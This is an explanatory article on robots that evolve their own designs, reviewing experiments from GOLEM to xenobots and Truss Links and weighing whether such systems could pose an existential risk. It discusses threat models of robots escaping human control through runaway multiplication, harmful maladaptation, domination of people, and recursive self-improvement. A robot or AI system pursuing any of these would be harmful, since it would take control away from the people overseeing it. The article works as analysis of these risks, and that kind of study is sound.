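# Do robots that evolve their own designs pose an existential risk? Bounded evolution and dangerous self-improvement compared

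## What are evolving robots, and why do their builders disagree about the danger?

Evolving robots are machines designed by an evolutionary process instead of an engineer. A computer program called an evolutionary algorithm scores a set of designs, then makes the next set by copying the better ones with small changes. After enough rounds, the designs usually score higher than the original ones, and some look unlike anything a person would have drawn. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, trace the idea of evolving robots to Karel Čapek's 1920 play, the source of the word "robot", in which a human character advises the last robots to breed like animals if they want to live. Evolutionary robotics became a research field in the 1990s. Most of its work uses computer simulation, but a few laboratories have moved part of the process into the physical world, where a machine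 builds each new robot and a camera measures how well it moves.

Machines that reproduce and change raise the worry that they might one day escape control and endanger everyone. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, supplied the usual term for a danger on that scale. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, among which he included even a conventional world war. A robot that killed its owner, or a swarm that ruined a region's harvest, would be far too limited to qualify. He also held that a danger can count as a risk before anyone knows whether it is physically possible. He counted the first atomic bomb because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although later knowledge ruled this out.

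### How a robot design evolves

Every evolving robot has a genotype, the coded description of its design, and a phenotype, the working robot that a person or machine builds from that description. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes an experiment in which a "mother robot", an arm with a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle, assembled small crawling robots from cubes. Some cubes contained a motor and a battery, and others were plain wood. Each crawler's genotype described how to assemble the robot more than what it would look like when finished. It had one to five genes, one for each cube. Each gene specified the type of cube, how the arm should turn it, where the arm should glue it and, for a motorised cube, how far and with what timing the motor should swing.

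The arm built each crawler in a generation and carried it to a test area, where an overhead camera recorded its movement for a few seconds. The fitness function, meaning the score that decides which designs the program copies, was the distance from the starting point divided by the testing time. The fittest genotypes passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program filled the remaining places with altered copies. It chose the parents at random in proportion to their fitness, so a crawler twice as fast was twice as likely to be chosen. Some alterations were mutations, in which the program added a gene, deleted one, or changed a single number. Others were recombinations, in which it joined the first few genes of one parent to the last few of another.

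Up to this point, the procedure resembles any other use of an evolutionary algorithm, such as designing an antenna. Robots differ because their offspring must be physically built. Eiben and colleagues explain that this is the hard part, while creating a new genotype is entirely digital and draws on decades of existing methods. In 2021, no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors. The practical substitute was to have robot arms assemble printed body parts and ready-made components from a store.

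Physical construction also rules out many designs that look acceptable as code. Brodbeck and colleagues' software checked every new genotype and discarded any whose crawler would be too heavy for the gripper, topple during assembly or jam its own motor. The check rejected about 19 per cent of the mutants produced from valid one-gene genotypes and 55 per cent of those from valid three-gene genotypes. People still had to take the crawlers apart by hand after each test and scrape off the glue.

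Another difficulty is that body and controller evolve together, so recombination can give a robot a motor that its inherited controller cannot drive. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, therefore proposes an "infancy" in which each new robot practises basic skills with its own body. Only robots that pass a test at the end of this period may become parents.

### When a process counts as evolution

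Calling all this "evolution" is more than a metaphor. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differences in reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in what makes for success, so the advantage carries over.

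Lewontin argued that a population will change as long as the three conditions hold. The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and they do not require a shortage of food or space, or even life. Lewontin cites experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. When that chemical was present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers and with unlimited supplies, the mutant would outnumber the original by about forty thousand to one after an hour.

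Later philosophers have made the wording more precise. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that reproductive success need not be heritable, as long as some trait that affects it is. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. He also sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, which he considers theoretically unimportant within biology.

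The Cambridge crawlers meet the conditions because their genotypes varied, their offspring inherited genes, and the faster ones left more descendants. But the crawlers did not reproduce themselves. A desktop computer chose the parents and wrote the new genotypes, and the arm built the offspring. Who does the copying and choosing may not matter in biology, but it matters for safety because whoever performs those steps can stop them. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems by whether people take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. If people do both, the system resembles a breeding farm. Engineers might raise robots for rainforest work in a mock-up garden, steer the selection, and halt the process once a good design appears. If people do neither, the system is closer to wild nature. Eiben's example is a robot factory on another planet that turns local soil and gases into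 raw material, while the robots pick mates by how well they perform their task and nobody oversees them directly.

### Self-modification, self-improvement and open-endedness

A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions forever without getting any better at evolving. Discussions of runaway machines are often unclear on this point, which three terms help to clarify.

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own design or code. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the idea as it applies to robots, distinguishes the two by whether a system changes its improver, the part that makes the improvements. A robot that learns to grasp and retains the skill has modified itself, but the process is recursive only if the robot also revises how it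 learns and uses the revised method in later learning. Such a loop could include robot bodies, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists with code and chip designs among the things that AI systems might improve for their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a point that the company said AI had not yet reached.

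Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of design instead of settling on a best one. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges. Endless novelty is too weak a test, because even a simple model can generate new entities without end that are all statistically much alike, as Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*. They also report a more useful distinction between optimisation, which searches a space of possibilities of fixed size, and expansion, which enlarges that space. The Cambridge experiment only optimised. Its designs were limited to what a handful of cubes and a fixed genetic code could express, and only the researchers could change the code, the stock of parts or the score. This is bounded evolution,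 in which people outside the system fix its design space, task, copying and resources.

### Iida's argument that evolving robots stay within bounds

Fumiya Iida, who led the Cambridge laboratory and helped to build the mother robot, argued for calm in an opinion article for general readers, *How we built a robot that can evolve* (Iida, 2015). He complained that people treat every advance in robotics as a step towards the apocalypse of the *Terminator* films, and warned that undue fear could stifle research. He agreed that some risks of artificial intelligence deserve to be taken seriously, and he called for careful monitoring and control of self-designing machines. But he concluded that evolving robots "are still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control".

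The article combines several premises that support that conclusion to very different degrees. One is that the children are simple. A crawler made of at most five cubes cannot build anything, so the machines of 2015 could not give rise to a line of robots that reproduced without the arm. But this does not justify the word "always", as Iida concedes when he says he sees no reason why children could not become mothers as the technology advances.

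Another premise is that the task is fixed. The researchers decided in advance to score the robots only on how quickly they crawled. Iida does not explicitly present this as a safety argument, but it is a large part of why "expected boundaries" is a fair description of the experiment. The premise holds only as long as the people in charge keep the task narrow and control the score.

The case for "always" therefore depends on the engineers' understanding. Iida says engineers build technology piece by piece by finding out why and how things work, and he thinks this separates evolving robots from biological creatures. But the same article praises the mother robot for shapes and movements that human engineers would have been unlikely to consider. A person can understand every step of a procedure without being able to predict what it will produce after several hundred repetitions. Such surprises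 are harmless when the robots are made of five cubes and some glue, but the article gives no argument about whether they would stay harmless with better parts and harder tasks.

### Eiben and colleagues: people design the process, and the process designs the robot

*Robot Evolution* appeared six years later, from a group that spanned computer science, ecology, philosophy and law. Its first author, Ágoston Eiben, has worked on physical robots that reproduce, so the disagreement is among builders. The paper is about what may come next in the field. It lists the Cambridge experiment among the field's landmarks but does not mention Iida's article.

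Eiben and colleagues' central idea is second-order engineering, in which people design an evolutionary system and that system designs the robot. In ordinary, first-order engineering, people design the robot themselves. The extra layer weakens people's influence on the robot because of how evolution works. Evolution proceeds through many failures, and when the trials are physical, each failure is a real machine with arbitrary features, some of which may be harmful. Evolution also tends to innovate by putting existing traits to new uses, and the direction and size of these innovations are hard to predict. Eiben and colleagues say that people do not yet adequately understand or control how the process unfolds, which directly contradicts Iida's strongest premise. Both sides accept that engineers understand the parts and the algorithm, but they disagree about whether this gives engineers control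 over what emerges.

Eiben and colleagues' other main argument is that robots have bodies, so animal-level intelligence might be enough for them to do significant harm. They point to ants and wasps, which accomplish together what no single insect could. Warnings about AI usually involve machines that can outthink people, which many find remote or implausible. The argument gives a reason to worry about less intelligent machines, but it is an analogy. The paper contains no model or experiment to show how much damage robots with insect-level intelligence could do, or how many of them it would take.

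Eiben and colleagues distinguish three risks:

- Multiplication: robots evolve high rates of reproduction, and their numbers exhaust space, energy or raw materials, at least locally. The comparison is with a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is a threat.
- Maladaptation: selection for a task favours behaviour that serves the task and harms people. Robots might pull down houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in the worst case injure anyone who got in the way.
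- Domination: robots become superior to people in intellect, strength or emotional steadiness, and end up arranging human life much as a parent arranges a child's.

Most of this is not existential by Bostrom's definition. A famine or a wave of wrecked houses would be terrible, but humanity could recover. Domination comes closest, since a lasting loss of self-government might count as a drastic loss of prospects. But the paper describes it in mild terms, saying that the robots may be benevolent and that human autonomy would shrink "at least partly". The paper argues for early precautions, such as confining reproduction to a central facility, and does not claim that evolving robots threaten extinction.

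There is hardly any dispute about the present state of the technology. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben says that the robots in existing experiments are very simple, have no sensors, and behave in such limited ways that physical versions would be practically useless. A clean safety record with such machines is weak evidence about later ones. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that experimenters currently avoid accidents by working in sparse, closed settings and fitting protective measures robot by robot. The record reflects these precautions and would look the same whether or not evolution were dangerous in a richer setting.

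### How widely researchers share Iida's confidence

No survey of evolutionary roboticists on the danger of a runaway seems to exist. The opinions on record come from a handful of individuals, mostly describing their own projects. They are thin evidence that many researchers have looked into the danger and found none, though press coverage can easily give that impression.

The fullest statement besides Iida's comes from Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab, one of the leaders of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project. The project, whose partners included Eiben's university in Amsterdam, set out to combine a robot fabricator with an evolutionary algorithm and run both without human help. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here*, Winfield says that a colony of such robots on another planet "cannot run away", because it would arrive with a limited stock of motors,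 sensors and electronics, these parts would fail over time, and eventually the fabricators would fail too. He adds that a central fabricator makes the process easy to stop.

Winfield's reassurance holds only while the robots cannot make their critical components from materials around them. He says that his team does not want to create von Neumann replicators by accident, and that doing so would be "a very bad idea". These are machines that build copies of themselves, which then build further copies, an idea the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in the 1940s. Matt Hale, who was building the project's fabricator, told Digital Trends that a fully autonomous system evolving robots for a real-world task was several decades away. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve with at least partial autonomy within about ten years of 2021. The two forecasts describe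 different milestones and may both be right.

### Two separate fears

Iida and Winfield reach similar conclusions from unrelated premises because they have different dangers in mind. Winfield's finite stock of parts would limit runaway multiplication, in which robots copy themselves faster than anything removes them. Iida's trust in engineers who understand each step applies more to runaway improvement, in which machines redesign themselves beyond anyone's ability to follow or restrain them. Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes has separate entries for the corresponding dangers. One is "gray goo", the accidental release of microscopic self-replicating robots that could consume the living world. Another is a badly programmed superintelligence, which might be told to solve a mathematical problem and convert the solar system into a calculating machine to do it.

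Runaway multiplication requires self-replication. Each robot, or the robots together, must be able to make working copies that can also make copies, and must find the energy and materials to keep doing so. The robots do not need to be intelligent, improve from one generation to the next, or evolve at all. Eiben and colleagues note that earlier researchers built physical robots that could construct replicas of themselves, but the replicas were identical, so selection had no differences to act on.

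Runaway improvement requires only a single system whose gains increase its capacity to make further gains. Iida introduced his work as a step towards artificial intelligence that can "design future versions of itself", but the mother robot designed only crawlers, and a faster crawler did not make the mother robot a better designer.

The maladaptation that worries Eiben and colleagues could occur without either kind of runaway. A single robot in an early generation could cut up a tyre if its fitness function rewarded collecting rubber regardless of where it came from.

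## What have evolving robots done so far?

Researchers have built robots that evolve and robots that copy themselves, but no robot in the landmark experiments did both. The evolving robots need a computer and an assembly arm or printer to produce their offspring, while the self-copying robots pass on no differences for selection to act on. A population would need both abilities to multiply and adapt without help.

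### Evolving in simulation, then building the winners

*Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* traces the first method for evolving robot bodies to Karl Sims. His creatures of the 1990s existed only in simulation. Their genotype was a network of building instructions, in which each node described a body part and its neurons, and each connection described how to attach the next part.

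*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) describes GOLEM, a program that evolved crawling machines in simulation and sent some of the winners to a 3D printer. As far as Lipson and Pollack knew, nobody had connected artificial evolution to an automatic construction system before. The robots were made of bars joined at their ends, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. They had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to their surroundings.

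The first population contained 200 empty designs, without a single bar or neuron. To make an offspring, the program copied a parent and applied at least one random change. Each kind of change had its own probability:

- 10 per cent for slightly altering the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection
- 3 per cent for splitting a bar or a joint and adding a new bar
- 3 per cent for attaching a neuron to a bar or detaching it
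- 1 per cent for adding or removing a loose bar or an unconnected neuron

Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural controller. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated tests. Several tens of generations usually passed before anything moved, because movement required a neural network with a changing output connected to a motor.

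The successful machines typically had about 20 building blocks. Some were symmetrical, although the fitness function did not reward symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines crawl in straighter lines and so cover more ground. They also noticed that running the program on several processors at once gave simple machines an unintended advantage, because simple machines finished their tests sooner than complex ones and therefore reproduced faster.

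Lipson and Pollack printed three of the evolved robots, which took between 12 and 22 hours each, and snapped the motors in by hand. One, a tetrahedron, was the slowest of the three in simulation but the fastest in reality. It crawled 38.4 centimetres, after a correction for its smaller printed size, compared with 38.5 in simulation. The other two did much worse than their simulations. A robot shaped like an arrow moved 22.5 centimetres instead of 59.6, and one that pushed itself along moved 23.4 instead of 85.1. Their limbs slipped on the real floor, which the simulation had failed to predict because it modelled friction badly.

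GOLEM could not correct this mismatch, which roboticists call the reality gap, because the printed robots' performance was never fed back into the program. The printed robots therefore had no descendants. Lipson and Pollack called the complete system "a primitive replicating robot", but it never made another computer or printer. They also wrote that "many, many further steps" were needed before the technology could become dangerous.

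### Testing every generation in hardware

Researchers can avoid the reality gap by building and testing every robot. Eiben and colleagues include two early examples in their list of landmarks, the Cambridge mother robot of 2015 and a 2012 study that used successive generations of physical robots called Tadros to test a hypothesis about the evolution of early vertebrates.

Brodbeck and colleagues ran the mother robot five times. Each run had ten generations of ten crawlers, so the arm built 500 designs in all. The table gives the average speed of the three fastest crawlers in the first and last generations.

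| Run | Ground | Main differences in the set-up | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Hard floor | Five tests per crawler | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 1b | Carpet | Three builds per crawler, with the motor cubes swapped around | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 1c | Carpet | Fixed motor settings, so that only the body could evolve | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 1d | Soft foam | Body and motor settings both free to evolve | 2.8 | 6.7 |
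| 2 | Soft foam | Good designs from earlier runs as the starting point, fixed motor settings, human help | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The speed gain ranged from 44 per cent in the last run to 139 per cent in run 1d, and speed at least doubled in three of the five runs. Iida's popular article describes hundreds of repetitions and a doubling of speed. The hundreds must refer to individual robots, because no run went beyond ten generations.

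Run 1c is the clearest evidence that evolution improved the bodies, because speed doubled even though the motors moved in the same way throughout. Comparisons between the runs are much weaker evidence, since Brodbeck and colleagues changed several conditions at once and ran each combination only once. The physical tests were also noisy. The top speed rose and fell noticeably between generations, although the program carried the best genotypes forward unchanged.

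About 96 per cent of construction attempts succeeded. A crawler that the arm failed to assemble received a fitness of zero, so the program selected for ease of assembly as well as speed.

In the first four runs, one type of body took over the population. Brodbeck and colleagues think that runs 1a and 1b became stuck at a local maximum, a design that small changes cannot improve even though better designs exist elsewhere. They measured variety with a formula from ecology,

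N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of crawlers that belong to type i. If a population contains four equally common types, N is 4, and it falls as one type becomes dominant. For body types, N lay between 4.0 and 7.7 in the first four runs and reached 10.5 in the last, which was still producing successful new shapes in its final generation.

But the last run also had the most human help. The researchers had switched off the software checks for stability and jamming, so someone had to hold up robots that would have toppled during construction and disable motors that might have hit a neighbouring cube. The extra variety came from allowing designs that the arm could not always build alone.

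### From a robot baby to a robot nursery

The Cambridge arm built and tested one crawler at a time, so the population existed only as a list of genotypes. The Robot Baby Project of 2016, at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, came closer to a physical population. Eiben and colleagues report that its genetically encoded robots shared an environment, which their offspring joined after "birth". Like the crawlers, these robots had no sensors. Eiben and colleagues present the project as a demonstration of reproduction and do not claim that the offspring outperformed their parents.

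The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, with teams in York, Bristol, Edinburgh and Amsterdam, aimed to add sensors and automatic construction. When robots combine printed parts with ready-made components, a genotype can vary the shapes of the parts and the number and position of the components. This allows far more kinds of body than a handful of identical cubes, though people still have to stock the components.

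It is less clear how much of the process ran without people. In a 2019 paper, Eiben and colleagues credit the project with "hands-free construction" but also call its Bristol facility "(semi) automated". In Research Outreach's *EvoSphere* (2022), Eiben said that making newborn robots would require human hands for some time. His proposed EvoSphere would combine a robot fabricator, a training centre for infant robots and an arena where adults work and reproduce. He thought that a version in which experimenters finished the assembly was two to four years away, and a fully hands-free one five to ten. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the Bristol machine could automate much of a robot's construction but could not yet support a whole evolving population. Neither source gives a number of generations or a performance gain for the project, so its results are hard to compare with those from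 Cambridge.

### Copying without heredity

Another line of research began with robots that could reproduce themselves from a set of cubes, described in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005). A Cornell University press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how the cubes, called Molecubes, worked. Each was about ten centimetres wide and contained a motor and the complete program for replication. Electromagnets on its faces let it grip and release other cubes. Its two halves could swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes could bend like an arm.

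To reproduce, a stack of four cubes bent over and placed its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then collected new cubes from feeding stations and added them to the copy. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy had to help by moving itself into position. The whole process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

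The Molecubes only rearranged finished modules. People made the cubes and restocked the feeding stations, and the table supplied electricity through contacts on its surface. Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell laboratory and had earlier worked on GOLEM, argued that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. He and Bryant Adams gave the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest but poorly in a desert. The Molecubes needed unusually favorable surroundings, in which most of the difficult work was already done. They also could not evolve, because they had no genotype and every copy was identical.

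### Xenobots and the loss of replication

Xenobots are small moving clusters of living cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Two of the researchers who make them disagree about the name. In *Biological Robots*, Sam Kriegman treats "xenobots" as another name for "reconfigurable organisms", while his co-author Douglas Blackiston avoids the word as non-technical. According to the biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS, the team's first computer-designed xenobots, published in January 2020, moved around a dish using pulsing heart tissue and could push tiny particles.

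In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the particles with loose frog cells. They began with spheres of about 3,000 cells, which swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surfaces. The team placed twelve spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells and left them overnight. The moving spheres pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop over five days into new swimming spheres. When the team left loose cells in a dish without any spheres, no new ones formed.

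The researchers call this kinematic replication, because the parents reproduce by moving material together instead of growing offspring from their own bodies. In four of five trials, the spheres produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

An evolutionary algorithm then searched for parent shapes that could keep the process going longer. It started with 16 random shapes and simulated a swarm of nine robots for each. It scored every swarm with

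f = g + s/p,

where g is the number of generations completed, s is the size of the largest pile at the end and p is the size that a pile needs to become an offspring. The fraction s/p let the program distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, even when neither swarm produced offspring. The program mutated the shapes, added a random newcomer and cut the population back to 16, favouring shapes that replicated well or came from younger lineages. Each search ran for 48 hours on eight graphics processors, and the team ran 49 searches.

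The best shape the team could make from real tissue resembled the letter C, with a narrow mouth that gathered loose cells. In three physical trials, C-shaped parents started lines that lasted two, three and four generations, compared with an average of 1.2 for the spheres. The shortest trial ended early because of a fungal infection. The spheres reached two generations only at the highest density of loose cells, and the C-shapes did better at lower densities. The evidence favours the C-shape, but five trials of spheres and three of C-shapes give only a rough idea of the size of its advantage.

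Yet the improvement did not pass to the next generation. The researchers had carved the C-shapes by hand with a hot wire and forceps, but the offspring were all spheres. They grew from loose cells that the team had supplied, not from their parents' cells. Larger first-generation offspring were associated with longer lines of descent, but this advantage faded as later generations shrank. The algorithm had evolved better founders in simulation, but the physical population did not continue that evolution.

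People also kept each line going by moving the offspring to a fresh dish, supplying more cells and choosing the twelve largest individuals as the next parents. Each round took about a week. The spheres could not feed themselves. They lived for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the original frog egg and then fell apart.

Kriegman and colleagues also simulated what a longer-lasting line might accomplish. Their simulated C-shapes accidentally pushed wires together, completing small electrical circuits. After each round, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes, each with more parts and more cells. After 50 divisions, the swarm had switched on 5,024 lights, and the total was growing roughly with the square of the number of divisions. That is slower than the exponential growth self-replicating machines can achieve in theory. Even this slower growth would require people to supply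 ever more cells, as the researchers acknowledge.

Moving clusters of this kind can be made without frog embryos. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes clusters that assemble themselves from adult human airway cells with unmodified genomes. This is evidence that the clusters can form, but not that they can replicate.

### Growing by absorbing other machines

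*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that grow during their lifetimes. Their modules, called Truss Links, are motorised bars with magnets at both ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. The researchers set two conditions for robot metabolism. A robot may receive physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

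In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. The robot's movement resembled that of the tetrahedron GOLEM had evolved 25 years earlier. On a ten-degree downhill slope, the extra link increased the robot's speed by 66.5 per cent but made its movement much more erratic.

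A person controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The team adjusted the surroundings and practised the controls over 37 attempts to fold a tetrahedron. After the final adjustment, the first success came on the sixth attempt. In another test, a finished tetrahedron helped lift flat arrangements of links into new tetrahedra. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up.

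Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with random commands to find out whether such structures could form by chance. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, partly because the links started in favourable positions. The tetrahedron never appeared. The researchers nevertheless conclude that links acting at random could grow on their own given enough time. Their main reason is that a human operator eventually made the tetrahedron, which proves that it is possible but gives little idea of how long it would take to form by chance.

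These experiments involved no evolution. The links had no genotype, and the more successful structures produced no offspring. The experiments instead demonstrated physical repair and growth. In one test, a robot dropped a link simulating a dead battery and replaced it with another it had found. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism* argues that robots must learn to look after themselves because people are giving them more work and cannot be relied on to maintain them all. Success would weaken one of Winfield's reassurances about his own project, that robots would eventually run down as their parts failed.

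### How the systems compare

The table below compares the systems on six abilities. Selection counts as happening without people if a program chooses the parents, even though people wrote the fitness function. Offspring count as able to reproduce only if they can physically make their own offspring, not if they just supply a genotype for another machine to build.

| System | Heredity | Variation | Selection without people | Building without people | Own supply of parts and energy | Offspring that can reproduce |
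|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM (2000) | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | Mostly; people added the motors | No | No |
| Molecubes (2005) | No | No | No | Yes, from finished cubes | No | In principle, if people supply more cubes |
| Cambridge mother robot (2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; more human help in the last run | No | No |
| Robot Baby Project (2016) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
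| Autonomous Robot Evolution (from 2019) | Yes | Yes | Intended | Partly | No | No |
| Replicating xenobots (2021) | No; offspring did not inherit the evolved shape | Shape in simulation; size in the dish | In simulation only | Offspring yes, founders no | No | Yes, for up to four generations |
| Truss Links (2025) | No | No | No | No; an operator steered the links | No | No |

None of the seven systems has its own supply of parts and energy. Finding raw materials and turning them into motors, batteries or living cells is much harder than assembling finished pieces, and whether robots can do it largely determines whether they could multiply out of control. The systems also don't combine heredity with offspring that can reproduce. The xenobots came closest to sustaining a line of descent, but they had no way to pass a useful change from one generation to the next.

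## How far can evolution go inside a fixed design space?

An evolutionary algorithm can produce only the designs that its genotype code can express and its stock of parts can supply. If the code has no gene for a wheel, mutation will never produce one, however long the process runs. This gives a reason to think that evolving robots will stay within bounds, and if no design within those bounds could do serious harm, no one needs to predict which one will evolve.

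An invented example makes the argument concrete. Suppose that every robot is a chain of five cubes, each with its own motor. A new cube can attach to any of five free faces of the cube before it, in any of four orientations. That makes 20 ways to add each of the last four cubes, or 20⁴ = 160,000 body shapes, including some in which the cubes would collide. Each motor has 100 settings, so every body has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible combinations of settings. The total is

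20⁴ × 100⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ designs.

A robot arm that took ten minutes to test each design would need about 30 billion years to try them all, more than twice the age of the universe. Yet every design is a five-cube crawler with no camera or gripper, and none can make another cube.

The 30 billion years is also a poor estimate of how long evolution would take to find a good crawler, because an evolutionary search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. In most runs, the Cambridge arm at least doubled its crawlers' speed after building only 100 of them.

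People can enlarge the space by changing the code. Allowing a sixth cube would multiply the number of designs by 2,000, and a code with no limit on length would, in principle, make the number infinite. But Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, points out that a longer genome can specify new kinds of design only if the extra genes can specify new traits. A chain of 500 cubes would be a much heavier crawler but still could not see or build anything.

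### What researchers mean by "open-ended"

Researchers who want evolution to escape such limits call their goal open-endedness. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) sort definitions of it into four groups: endless novelty, unbounded evolution, endless growth in complexity, and the essence of life. They consider growth in complexity too strict a test because evolution can keep producing new forms without making them more complex.

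Mark Bedau's evolutionary activity statistics gave researchers a way to measure unbounded evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* explains that the statistics track how long components, such as genes or whole genotypes, persist in a population. Persistence suggests that a component is useful, because selection tends to remove those that are not. If new components keep arriving and lasting, the population is still adapting. A few computer models have passed Bedau's test, but Banzhaf and colleagues note that these models are far less diverse and complex than nature, which casts doubt on the test.

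*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) offers a more mathematical definition, based on repetition. A row of ten cells, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If the row follows one fixed rule and nothing outside affects it, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. The paper calls a system's evolution unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than an isolated system of the same kind would be expected to. A row of cells can do this if its rule changes over time. In the paper's simulations, the most successful rows were those whose rule depended on their own current state. But a row of ten cells still has only 1,024 states, whatever order it passes through them in.

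Banzhaf and colleagues instead sort novelty into three grades, based on how much of a description of the system a scientist would have to rewrite to account for it. Taylor uses the same grades under different names.

| What the scientist must change | Banzhaf and colleagues' term | Taylor's term | Taylor's example, in simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the values or combinations in the existing model | Variation | Exploratory novelty | Limbs of a new length |
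| The model, but not the concepts behind it | Innovation | Expansive novelty | Legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| The concepts themselves | Emergence | Transformational novelty | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Banzhaf and colleagues disagree with Taylor about whether variation alone can be open-ended. They say it cannot. A running car, for example, goes through many changes, but none of them alters the number or kinds of parts it has. Taylor says it can, because some fixed spaces are so large that evolution could not visit every useful design within the lifetime of the universe.

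The invented crawlers could therefore never be open-ended in Banzhaf and colleagues' sense. They might be open-ended in Taylor's sense, but only if useful new designs kept appearing. Taylor argues that this won't happen if individuals don't interact and the fitness function never changes, because the population will get stuck at a local maximum. In Taylor's view, the conditions for success have to keep changing, for example because competitors are evolving too.

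Even the higher grades of novelty eventually run out in a finite world. Emergence often means that many units combine into a larger one, as cells do in an animal. Banzhaf and colleagues calculate that if m units combine at every level, a single unit at level k contains mᵏ of the most basic units. With ten units per level, one unit at the sixth level needs a million basic ones. They therefore conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be open-ended in theory. They call a system "effectively open-ended" if it still has room for new kinds of things to appear. They think the living world meets this weaker standard for innovation but are unsure about emergence.

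### Open-ended to an observer, but still bounded

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system produce a series of items, such as designs or strategies, and tries to guess what later ones will be like. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

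- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning, some future item will always be harder to predict.
- Learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the series makes any given future item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns that every dot is random, and after that the static never becomes harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability condition, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

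According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets both conditions for a human observer. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its play improved their results against it. But AlphaGo could only place stones on a board under rules that people had written. It shows that a system can keep surprising an observer without leaving a fixed and harmless space.

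Hughes and colleagues also describe "finitely" open-ended systems, which stay open-ended only up to some time horizon. AdA, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world, trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks were not rich enough, and its neural network was not large enough, to sustain further novelty. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, should level off once its agents can handle every terrain that the course parameters can describe.

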